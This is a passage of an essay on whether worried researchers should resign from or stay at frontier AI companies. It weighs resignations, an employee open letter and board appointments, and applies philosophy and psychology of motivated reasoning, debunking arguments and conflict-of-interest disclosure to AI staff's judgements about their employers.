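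Coxon's sacrifice makes his sincerity easier to believe, but not his being right about Anthropic more likely. Someone who stayed may also have made a sacrifice, for instance by turning down better-paid work elsewhere. The cost of leaving also depends heavily on when someone leaves. Axios points out that other researchers who resigned over safety had worked for years and had presumably already received their shares. People who are already rich can leave more easily than new employees with a mortgage.

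### Paul Christiano joins OpenAI's board

Paul Christiano moved in the other direction, returning to OpenAI in September 2026 as a member of its board and its safety committee. He had left in 2021 to start a non-profit for alignment research. Axios reports that he shares the fear of AI entering a rapid cycle of self-improvement and thinks "most people could die" if humanity loses control. Those statements explain why he thinks oversight matters, but not why he thinks he can do more good on this board than outside it.

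The argument from replaceability is stronger for Christiano, as a director, than for an engineer. He doesn't train models, so he adds little to their capabilities, and if he had declined, OpenAI would probably have appointed somebody less worried about alignment. But he has only one vote, and his reputation may reassure people who would otherwise demand more from the company.

If a company's staff mostly believe in its leader or its mission, they can overrule even a united board whose job is to restrain the company. In November 2023, OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft unless he returned, and he was reinstated within five days. Christiano's influence may therefore depend partly on who else has joined and who has left.

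### What 1,300 signatures show

In July 2026, employees of several frontier companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that more than 1,300 people signed it, including senior researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The signatories called for tools to deliberately slow the pace of automated AI development, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors. Two months later, Dario Amodei asked the industry to slow down.

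The letter shows that some employees who haven't resigned are also concerned about the pace of AI. Signing a letter that their employer's critics can see takes more commitment than ticking a box on an anonymous survey. But the letter can't show how common the concern is. The OpenAI employees who defended Altman made up more than nine-tenths of a single company, whereas the signatories of this letter came from several companies of very different sizes. If 10,000 people could have signed, the 1,300 signatories would be 13% of them, but if 40,000 could have, they would be about 3%.

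People who didn't sign may have disagreed with the request, feared for their careers or never seen it. Some who did sign may have been more worried about cyberattacks or unemployment than about extinction. The request was also moderate enough to attract people with quite different views of their employers, and signing didn't require them to stop working on the next model. An engineer can want the world to have a way to slow AI development without thinking that anyone should use it this year, and she can support a slowdown for everybody while opposing one for her company alone.

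### Resigning or staying to object

A researcher who resigns stops contributing to work she thinks is dangerous, and can speak more freely. Resigning is also more convincing evidence of her sincerity than criticising the company while still taking its salary. If she stays, she keeps her access to information and her chance to influence decisions, and her job doesn't go to somebody less concerned.

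The economist Albert Hirschman observed in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that the people who care most about an organisation's decline are often the first to leave, which removes those who would have complained most effectively. Even one departure can matter. Suppose four of seven managers favour delaying a model. If one of the four resigns in protest and her successor wants to release it, the majority now favours release.

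But Hirschman also saw how an organisation can make dissent harmless. Some officials who opposed the Vietnam War stayed in Lyndon Johnson's administration, where they became its official doubters. Their colleagues could predict their objections and felt they had heard both sides, and the doubters felt they had done their duty. The threat to resign gave the doubters some power until everybody knew they would never carry it out. A safety researcher who objects to each new model and then helps to launch it could end up in much the same position.

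Safety researchers have a stronger case for staying than capability researchers do, unless they agree with Coxon that helping one of the companies in the race is complicity. The case for leaving depends partly on what people do next. *It's time for safety conscious researchers to leave Anthropic*, a satirical April Fools' post, urged them to found a new, safer frontier company and claimed that nobody had tried this before. Anthropic's founders had done this when they left OpenAI, so resigning in protest can add another competitor to the race.

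A resignation can still get public attention after several similar warnings, though defenders of staying might expect people to get used to resignations. More senior people had issued much the same warning as Coxon at least four times since 2023 (Fortune, 2026), yet his post reached over 100 million views. Fortune thinks the difference was mostly in the post's reach and the political climate. The reaction of people who had stayed also helped. Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, writes that replies such as Evan Hubinger's were more shocking than the resignation itself. Coxon had no further stake in Anthropic, and Hubinger could confirm as a current insider that the fear was real. The warning would probably have had less effect if both had resigned or both had stayed.

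Coxon asked researchers whether they would put their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or would "call for different conditions", which people can do while still employed. He did not tell everyone to leave. In one online discussion, a man who put the chance that AI kills everyone at over 50% argued that worried staff should stay until enough of them were ready to demand a pause together. He thought a strike by a few people now would only get them fired. Another participant replied that companies would hardly dare to fire expensive researchers in front of the press, and that in a year or two it might be too late.

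Both worries would be smaller if people could promise to act only when enough others had promised too. An engineer might sign a pledge to stop work once 500 colleagues had also signed. She would risk little by signing early, and would no longer have to assume that her refusal would change nothing. OpenAI's staff showed in 2023 that they could organise on that scale in a few days, but they were demanding the return of a chief executive on whom the value of their shares partly depended, whereas stopping work on the next model could cost them a great deal of money.

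## Telling a good reason from a rationalisation

An engineer deciding whether to sign such a pledge will probably hear that she approves of her company only because it pays her. She could answer that her critics disapprove of it only because their friends do. Both could be right about each other without having shown whether the company makes a catastrophe more or less likely. Still, the origin of a belief can be a reason to trust it less.

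### The debunking argument

A debunking argument is an argument that a belief deserves less trust because of what caused it. Against a capability researcher, it might run like this:

1. She believes that her work does good because she benefits from believing it.
2. She would benefit from believing it whether or not it was true.
3. People should put less trust in a belief that they would hold whether or not it was true.
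4. So she should be less confident that her work does good.

*When and Why People Deem Explanations “Debunking”* gives the usual philosophical form of a debunking argument, which follows a 2011 paper by Guy Kahane. This form has a more drastic conclusion, that the believer should abandon the belief. In the example, a virus makes people think sunlight is extremely dangerous. Someone who believes this and then learns she has the virus loses her reason for avoiding the sun.

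A salary differs from that virus because, although it may make a researcher look harder for points in the company's favour, she still has to find some. In *Suspiciously Convenient Beliefs and the Pathologies of (Epistemological) Ideal Theory*, the philosopher Worsnip defends a milder argument. If a belief is suspiciously convenient, that is some evidence that motivated reasoning produced it. Motivated reasoning, in turn, is some evidence that the belief goes beyond what the person's evidence supports. Someone who learns this should become less confident in the belief, though she need not give it up.

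Suppose that 30% of people reason with a bias on some question. They always reach the convenient answer, and everyone else reaches it half the time. Among people who hold the convenient belief, the share who reasoned with a bias is then

0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5) ≈ 46%.

So a convenient belief is grounds for suspicion, but on these figures slightly more than half of the people who hold it reached it honestly.

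The argument is weaker for AI staff than for one of Worsnip's examples, a billionaire who becomes convinced that income tax is theft. The billionaire would be rich whatever he thought about tax, so it would be quite a coincidence if impartial reasoning had led him to the belief that suits him. A researcher's belief, however, may have led her to her job. People who think a frontier company does harm mostly don't work there, so its staff would have convenient beliefs even if they had all reasoned perfectly. Convenience is better evidence of bias when someone changed her mind after getting the job offer. Even an unbiased researcher has reason to be less confident, though, because people whose honest errors favour a company are the most likely to join it.

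Finding a motive for someone's belief about AI is also poor evidence of why they hold it, because it is too easy to find a motive for any such belief. If a company's staff say the danger is great, a sceptic can say they want their product to look powerful, and if they say it is small, a sceptic can say they want to avoid regulation.

People can also object that having a stake in a question sometimes helps a person answer it correctly. A climber would like to think her rope is sound, but she has a stronger interest in being right about it. AI researchers would die in a catastrophe along with everyone else, so they have a reason to judge the size of the danger correctly. They have much less reason to judge their own contribution to it correctly, because one person's work barely changes her own chance of survival.

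### Bulverism and the genetic fallacy

Some people would reject all of this as a genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging a claim by its origin instead of its merits. C. S. Lewis attacked one form of it in his 1940s essay *Bulverism*. A fictional boy named Ezekiel Bulver hears his father say that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. His mother replies, "Oh you say that because you are a man." Ezekiel concludes that he never needs to refute anyone again, because he can assume that his opponent is wrong and explain what caused the error.

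Lewis compared this with checking a bank balance. If a man thinks he has a lot of money in the bank, a friend can't find out whether he does by studying his wishes. The friend has to check the figures, and it is worth asking whether the man wanted to be rich only if they turn out to be wrong.

Lewis is right about anything that people can check. If an Anthropic researcher publishes an experiment, her shares don't matter to somebody who repeats it and gets the same result. But nobody can check the race argument like this, because nobody knows how much a new company makes others rush or how much safer a careful company is. Outsiders often have to rely on the judgement of somebody who seems to know more, and then her interests matter, most of all when she says that her friends would agree with her if they had seen what she has seen inside the company.

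Worsnip similarly replies that motivated reasoners can produce sophisticated arguments whose only flaw is giving one consideration slightly too much weight, which critics can seldom prove. If critics had to prove this before questioning motives, people could defend very suspicious beliefs almost indefinitely. This is a fair worry, but permission to question motives is just as easy to abuse, since someone who dislikes the founders of Mechanize can mention their business and never read their essay. We can reasonably give less weight to a speaker's unsupported word when she profits from a claim, though it would be a fallacy to conclude that the claim is false for that reason.

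### When the cause of a belief matters

In 1961 the philosopher G. A. Cohen chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school. He later noticed that philosophers of his generation who had studied at Oxford tended to accept that some statements are true purely because of what their words mean, while those who had studied at Harvard tended to deny it. Both groups knew the same arguments. Cohen found this disturbing, because choosing Oxford was no reason to think the view common there was right. A researcher could have the same worry if she realised she would probably hold the opposite opinion of Anthropic if she had first worked at MIRI.

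*Irrelevant Influences* (Vavova 2016) asks when people should be troubled that a belief of theirs has a cause with no bearing on whether it is true. Such causes can't always be a reason for doubt, because every belief has them. Roger White, who doubts that they matter much in themselves, pointed out that he wouldn't know David Hume was born in 1711 if he had never studied philosophy. His choice of subject has no bearing on when Hume was born, but it doesn't make him doubt the date. Similarly, a woman who knows about reward hacking only because OpenAI hired her has no reason to doubt that it happens. Worsnip replies to White that studying philosophy is no sign of bad reasoning, whereas a belief's convenience is.

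White also argued that the only problem in a case like Cohen's, if there is one, is that other intelligent people disagree. Vavova replies that if people learned that a dictator had brainwashed all of them, they would have good reason to doubt their beliefs even though nobody disagreed. Similarly, if every AI researcher held shares in a frontier company, their agreement that the companies did good would not be very reassuring.

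Her main example is an imaginary experiment. A woman watches a short video, reads some data on pet therapy for elderly patients, and becomes convinced that it works. Then the experimenters tell her that hidden cues in the video primed half the participants to misread the data, and that they can't say which half she was in. She can't reasonably conclude that she wasn't primed because pet therapy does work, since that relies on the belief she has just learned to doubt. She always knew that someone might have tampered with her judgement, but now there is a 50% chance that someone did.

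Vavova concludes that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken. The reason has to be independent of the belief and of the arguments for it. An Anthropic employee therefore can't answer a charge of bias by repeating the race argument, however convincing she finds it, and her critics can't prove the charge by assuming that Anthropic does harm.

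How someone should revise a belief also depends on which way the influence pushed them, and they may not know. An employee's shares may make her too calm about AI while her friends on the safety team make her too frightened of it. Vavova accepts that people sometimes learn that something has probably distorted their thinking without learning how to correct for it.

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought that someone with good reasons for a belief could count herself lucky that her upbringing had led her to it. If her reasons are good, lowering her confidence may well take her further from the truth. Worsnip objects that philosophers who defend this view tend to assume in their examples that the person's reasons are good. A real employee has no such assurance, and biased reasons feel much the same to her as sound ones.

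### What an insider's approval is worth

Some numbers show how far an outsider should discount a biased person's opinion. Suppose that an employee would call her company's work beneficial 90% of the time if it was beneficial, and 60% of the time if it wasn't. An outsider who thinks the two are equally likely hears her approve of the work. The chance that it is beneficial rises only to

0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.6) = 60%.

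If she says instead that the work does harm, the chance that it does rises to

0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.1) = 80%.

An employee's approval of her lab's work is weak evidence that the work is beneficial. Her criticism is more informative, because she seldom criticises beneficial work. If employees formed their opinions independently, it would take four approving colleagues to outweigh one critic. In practice colleagues copy one another, so it would take more.

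The same reasoning applies to committed opponents. Suppose an opponent would call a frontier company harmful 90% of the time if it was harmful and 60% of the time if it was doing good. For an outsider who started at 50%, his criticism would raise the chance that the company is harmful only to 60%, while his praise would raise the chance that it does good to 80%. If Yudkowsky ever said that a company had a good plan for making superintelligence safe, people should take that seriously.

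Talk of extinction can make a product sound powerful, so an insider who says that AI might kill everyone isn't necessarily speaking against her interests. Evan Hubinger's admission that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for keeping a superhuman system aligned is harder to explain as marketing. But it isn't a claim that his company does harm, so the 80% figure doesn't apply to it.

### The argument over MIRI's salaries

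The founders of Mechanize faced the debunking argument when somebody reposted their essay against Yudkowsky and Soares on an online forum. One reader called the essay's arguments reasonable but hard to trust, because the founders' business was to speed up AI. Another replied that the same suspicion applied to Yudkowsky and Soares. This reader said that MIRI paid Yudkowsky $600,000 a year and Soares $235,000, and that the money would probably stop if they announced that the risk of extinction was very low. The reader added that they had fewer alternatives than the founders of Mechanize, who could use their technical skills for safety work.

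Others thought the comparison was poor. Soares had been a software engineer at Microsoft and Google and could easily earn more by going back, whereas a founder of Mechanize would probably become a billionaire if the company succeeded. Yudkowsky wrote in the same discussion that someone had once given him cryptocurrency, separately from MIRI, partly so that he would feel freer to speak or change his mind. He had also sharply changed MIRI's mission twice. In 2001, he realised that alignment might be a problem and said so to a donor who had been paying him to work directly on more capable AI. In the early 2020s, he decided that researchers would not solve alignment in time.

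One of Mechanize's founders defended both himself and Yudkowsky against the charge that they held their views for money. He thought Yudkowsky could fairly easily find other work at the same salary. He admitted that the charge was more plausible against himself, but said he had argued against AI risk concerns in hundreds of posts and conversations since at least 2023, and had not intended to start an AI company until shortly before he did. If he had only wanted money, he could have kept quiet, or founded a company that called itself safety-focused and did capability work anyway. A reader replied that this was a good answer to a charge of lying but not to one of motivated reasoning, because people will give up a lot to keep believing their own story about themselves.

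The point about MIRI's salaries shows that nobody can dismiss the founders of Mechanize because of money and then take Yudkowsky's word at face value. It doesn't show that the two sides are equally biased, which depends partly on how much each person would lose by changing his mind. If Yudkowsky could earn $600,000 elsewhere, he would lose little money but much of his standing among people who admire his warnings. The founder himself thought that friends and colleagues influence people's views much more than money does.

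The larger sum isn't necessarily the stronger temptation, either. One participant measured incentives by wellbeing, on the common assumption that it rises with the logarithm of what a person spends. A 1% chance of a hundredfold income is worth about as much money, on average, as a certain doubling. In wellbeing, however, the two gains are

0.01 × ln 100 ≈ 0.05 and ln 2 ≈ 0.69,

so the certain one is about 15 times as attractive. If temptation biases people in proportion to wellbeing, which nobody has shown, a secure salary could influence someone as much as a long shot at billions. Google's deal with Mechanize has since made the founders' gain much less of a long shot.

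Two people whose interests bias them in opposite directions can both be wrong, and the truth need not lie halfway between them. If readers can't rely on either side's word, they have more reason to examine the arguments, but in this discussion they mostly didn't. One participant regretted that only one comment so far had dealt with the substance of the essay, and a long exchange about money ended with a moderator reprimanding someone for insults.

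### Some tests

People can look for independent evidence of the kind Vavova has in mind without first deciding whether a company does good. They can check what someone wrote before she had an offer. The founder of Mechanize can point to his old posts, and Carlsmith to years of published work on AI risk. A dated record is good evidence that a particular job did not create a belief. But a student may hope to work at OpenAI for years before she gets an offer, and her opinions may already suit that hope. The record may also address a different question, as Carlsmith's addresses the danger of AI and not whether to work at Anthropic. Someone who has believed the same thing for decades may also just be stubborn. One participant in the argument over MIRI complained that Yudkowsky's main views dated from about 2005 and that the success of deep learning hadn't changed them.

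It also helps to check any predictions that follow from a person's reasons. Amodei's Race to the Top implies that competitors will copy Anthropic's good practices, and Altman promised to match its commitment to embedded evaluators. But a company might match a popular promise even if the Race to the Top doesn't work. If a company would do so 80% of the time when it works and 60% of the time when it doesn't, Altman's promise raises an initial 50% probability that it works to about 57%. A failed prediction can be stronger evidence, as with Anthropic's hope that governments and other companies would act once a model crossed one of its danger thresholds. Most reasons for taking a job don't lead to such definite predictions, and an employee who correctly forecasts the pace of AI progress has not shown that her own work makes AI safer.

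Sacrifices help to separate people who hold a belief from people who only profess it. An executive who says that safety comes first and then gives up a profitable release gives better evidence of believing it than one who only says it. But outsiders often find it hard to judge how much someone has given up, and people can make sacrifices for false beliefs. If dissonance theorists are right, a sacrifice may even strengthen a rationalisation.

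An employee can most easily test her own reasoning by asking whether she would accept the same argument from a rival. If she thinks Anthropic must stay at the frontier because less careful companies are there, she can imagine an engineer at xAI making the same argument for xAI, or one in Beijing making it for a Chinese company. If she would reject it from them, she needs to say what makes her own case different. There may be a real difference, such as a better safety record, but the rival will claim one too. Someone can also pass this test and still be wrong, for instance by accepting bad arguments from every company.

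Some experimental evidence supports this last test. In a 1984 study by the psychologists Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read research on whether it deters murder. Participants still favoured the research that agreed with them when asked to be as fair as possible. They were much less biased when told to ask themselves whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had reached the opposite result. Telling people to be objective may achieve little because most think they already are.

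### The bias blind spot

People tend to notice bias in others more readily than in themselves. In 2002 the psychologists Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross described several common biases to Stanford students and asked how much each one affected them and the average American. The students generally thought they were less susceptible. The psychologists called this the bias blind spot and found it again among travellers at an airport.

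Part of the explanation seems to be that people judge themselves and others on different evidence. A researcher judges a colleague by what he does, such as accepting the shares and then praising the company, but judges herself by whether she remembers being swayed by money. Motivated reasoning leaves no such memory, so she learns very little from not finding one.

Intelligence doesn't seem to help people see their own biases. Richard West, Russell Meserve and Keith Stanovich reported in 2012 that people who did better on tests of cognitive ability had blind spots at least as large as other people's. People who were more aware of their own biases were no better at overcoming them. An AI company whose staff are unusually clever and have all read about motivated reasoning can't assume they are safe from it.

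White suggested that someone who learns of a suspicious influence should reassess her arguments, but Worsnip points out that the reassessment is open to the same bias as the original judgement. An employee who rereads the case for joining Anthropic after three years there may find it even more convincing and be unable to tell whether that is because the case is good. It would probably be more useful to show her reasons to someone with no stake in the answer. Critics have blind spots too, and a friend who campaigns against AI companies is not an impartial judge of her job.

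### Precautions and the evidence for them

People are bad at noticing their own bias, so it makes sense for them to limit its effects in advance. One way is to set an exit condition, an event that would lead them to leave a job or stop a project. In 1992, Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw tested several remedies for escalation of commitment. Using imaginary money, as in Staw's earlier experiment, they found that people were less inclined to keep funding a failing product if they had set a minimum result beforehand.

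A good exit condition is an event that visibly happens or doesn't. An engineer who writes that she will leave "if the company becomes reckless" will have to decide later what counts as reckless, when she has more shares and more friends there. She has less room to argue with herself if her condition is that the company releases a model its outside evaluators asked it to hold back. But a narrow condition can easily miss whatever goes wrong, and she may never learn what the evaluators said. She can also rewrite a private condition without anyone noticing, so giving a dated copy to a friend outside the company is worthwhile.

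One of Carlsmith's conditions for staying at Anthropic is that he can still write what he wants. When he writes about anything except his work there, he has to make clear that he speaks only for himself, and he informally tells Anthropic's communications staff what he plans to write about AI. He acknowledges that social pressure could restrict him where the agreement doesn't, and that people may treat his opinions differently now. He can check how much he publishes, but he would find it harder to notice if he had stopped thinking of certain subjects.

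To protect his judgement, he plans to keep talking to people with a range of views on AI. He won't promise never to agree more with his colleagues, because he doesn't think he has enough reason now to distrust his later conclusions. That seems right, since such a promise would keep him from learning anything that might change his mind. He also wants to be able to bear a fall in the value of the whole AI industry, not just of Anthropic, because he already owned shares in other companies that would benefit from AI. Giving up only his Anthropic equity would still leave him with a financial interest in the industry's success.

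Giving up equity may help other people more than it helps the employee. One Anthropic employee, replying to Carlsmith's post, said he had considered irrevocably committing all of his shares to charity or never taking possession of them. He doubted this would much improve his decisions. His main reason for considering it was that an employee who plainly had no financial bias might be useful in a crisis. In the earlier example, suppose giving up her shares makes an employee 30% likely to approve of harmful work, instead of 60%. Her approval would then raise an outsider's confidence in the work from 50% to 75%, rather than to 60%. No experiment has shown that giving up shares has an effect that large, and her colleagues could still influence her judgement.

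Raemon's advice to keep at least three plans one really believes in addresses a different problem, that a person with only one plan has a strong reason to think it is good. Raemon wrote that he was still fairly confused about Anthropic after much thought, but that in his experience having real alternatives was a necessary step towards thinking clearly about one's main plan. This is only one man's experience, but Edward Hirt and Keith Markman found some related evidence in 1995. In their research, people who had to explain how a different outcome could happen became less attached to the one they had first explained. An employee could list two jobs she would never take and still have no real alternatives. If she applies for a job elsewhere and gets an offer, she will know that she has another job to go to.

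Disclosing a conflict of interest is the easiest precaution, but it can backfire, as Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore showed in 2005. Students estimated the value of a jar of coins they had seen only briefly, with advice from others who could study it closely. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was accurate, while others earned more when it was high. Advisers rewarded for high estimates suggested roughly $20 on average when their conflict of interest was secret, and roughly $24 when the students knew about it. Students who knew about the conflict discounted the advice, but not by enough, and their estimates ended up further from the truth than when it was secret.

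The advisers may have felt freer to exaggerate once they had given a warning, or may have exaggerated because they expected their advice to be discounted. An Anthropic employee who begins a defence of the company by mentioning her shares could also exaggerate without meaning to, and her readers would have to guess how much to discount what she says. Disclosure may work better when people can still avoid the conflict. In experiments that Sunita Sah and Loewenstein published in 2014, advisers more often avoided a conflict of interest when they knew they would have to disclose it. If AI companies had to publish how much equity each member of a safety committee held, some members might decide to hold none.

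Saccardo and Serra-Garcia's experiments on financial advice suggest that candidates may guard against bias by weighing the evidence before they have an offer. Advisers who asked to see the evidence before learning their commission were less biased than the others only if they did see it first, so wanting to be impartial evidently wasn't enough.

A candidate can't forget what frontier companies pay, but she can imitate this order to some extent. Before she applies, she could write down what she thinks of the company, what would change her mind, and how good another job would have to be for her to prefer it. She could then send this to several people whose opinions of the company she doesn't know. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded in a 1999 review that people consider a question more even-handedly when they learn, before making up their minds, that they will have to explain their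 reasoning to an audience whose views they don't know. If the offer later changes her assessment, she and her readers can see which parts changed and ask whether she learned anything new besides the salary.
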